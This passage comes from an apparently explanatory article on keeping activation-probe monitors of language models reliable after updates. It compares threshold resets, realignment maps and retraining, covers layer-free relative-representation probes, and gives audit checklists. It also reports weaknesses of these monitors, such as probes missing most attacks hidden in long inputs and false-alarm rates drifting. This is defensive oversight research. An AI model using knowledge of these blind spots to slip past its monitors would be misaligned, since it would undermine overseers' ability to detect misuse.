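A reset can't improve the ranking, so detection may still be worse than before. In the Mistral case, the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 79.1 to 35.1 per cent, below the original 39.6 per cent. The stored prompts also have to resemble the real traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a reset on harmless prompts from a different source left the rate off target.

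Realignment takes more work. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fits a map A from the new activations h to the old ones, and applies the old probe to A h instead of h. This requires the old weights or stored activations, but one map per layer works for every monitor on that layer. Duan tried it on 216 cases, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. Success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results exceeded it. The personal-information probes, originally at an AUROC of 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861.

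Shire and Kim reached a less favourable conclusion. On their two groups of public updates and their nine LoRA runs, they tried one map fitted by ridge regression and another restricted to rotations and reflections. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the restricted map.

The two papers disagree mainly because they measure different things. Duan checked whether realignment restores a ranking that had collapsed. In Shire and Kim's cases the ranking had never failed, so there was nothing to restore by that measure. A map that fits well on average can still misplace the highest 1 per cent of harmless scores, and those determine the false-alarm rate. Duan doesn't say how the maps were fitted, so the results can't be compared exactly. Realignment looks like a good repair for a direction that has moved, but the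 operator still has to set a new threshold afterwards.

Retraining takes the most work, because it needs labelled examples of the behaviour. Duan used up to 1,000 labelled prompts per monitor, and Shire and Kim used 4,000. Retraining is worth doing when the ranking has failed and realignment doesn't restore it. It would have helped little in Shire and Kim's updates, where it typically changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

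| What the check finds | Repair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking intact, false-alarm rate off | Reset the threshold | Harmless prompts, new version only |
| Ranking worse, no new labels | Realign, then reset the threshold | Unlabelled prompts through both versions, plus harmless prompts |
| Ranking still poor after realignment | Retrain, then set a new threshold | Labelled prompts, new version only |

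### A monitor without a layer

One way to avoid depending on a location is to build a monitor that doesn't use one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) for each prompt x. They then describe the prompt by its angles to a fixed set of 300 to 600 example prompts, or anchors:

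R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Every model produces the same number of angles, whatever its depth or width, so a probe trained on R(x) in one model can run on another. The operator only has to pass the anchors through the new model once and needs no labels. On average, transferred probes kept 85 to 99 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model, depending on the task. They degraded less than ordinary probes after LoRA fine-tuning of two Qwen models.

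Transfer can still fail without warning. A transferred probe for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, so transferred probes need the same checks as ordinary monitors.

### What to record and what to recheck

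Developers already use probes in deployed models. Shire and Kim cite Google DeepMind researchers who state that their findings informed probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Those researchers also found that probes can fail even when the model has not changed. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that standard probes trained on short inputs missed 99 per cent of attacks in long inputs, while the team's best design missed 3 per cent. If an update lets users submit longer texts, the audit has to include long texts too.

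| What to record | What to recheck after an update |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, quantization method and number of bits | That the audit covers the version users receive |
| Prompt format, system prompt and typical input length | The monitor on the new format and on the longest inputs |
| Layer and token position | New probes at that layer and at several others |
| Direction, offset and scaling of the activations | The old probe's AUROC on labelled prompts |
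| Threshold and the harmless prompts behind it | The number of alarms on those same prompts |
| Results of a behavioural test | The same test on the new version |

Many probes first scale each activation coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a step that is easy to overlook. When Shire and Kim recomputed the means and standard deviations on simulated live traffic, in which 99 per cent of prompts were harmless, the false-alarm rate rose to between 5 and 24 times the target.

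Thresholds also depend on the prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest to set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of unsafe prompts. With the same base models, the same threshold caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic prompts from another collection.

Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts is the most useful quick check. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, it identified 94 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2 per cent of those doubled or halved cases. Using more prompts makes the check more precise. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 1,000 prompts should produce about 10 alarms, give or take 3 by chance, and 5,000 should produce about 50, give or take 7.

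After an update, an operator with many monitors can first recheck the ones most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict failures from information available before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy and the kind of update. When only 30 per cent of cases could be rechecked, following the model's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. The model was only slightly better than a lookup table at predicting failures in a language model that wasn't in its training data.

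The behavioural test is the only check that a better probe can't replace. For refusal, it is the same comparison of replies needed for a quantized model, and it should count harmful answers as well as refusals. The test has to run at the precision users receive, because two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently, as they did with the preference for pandas.
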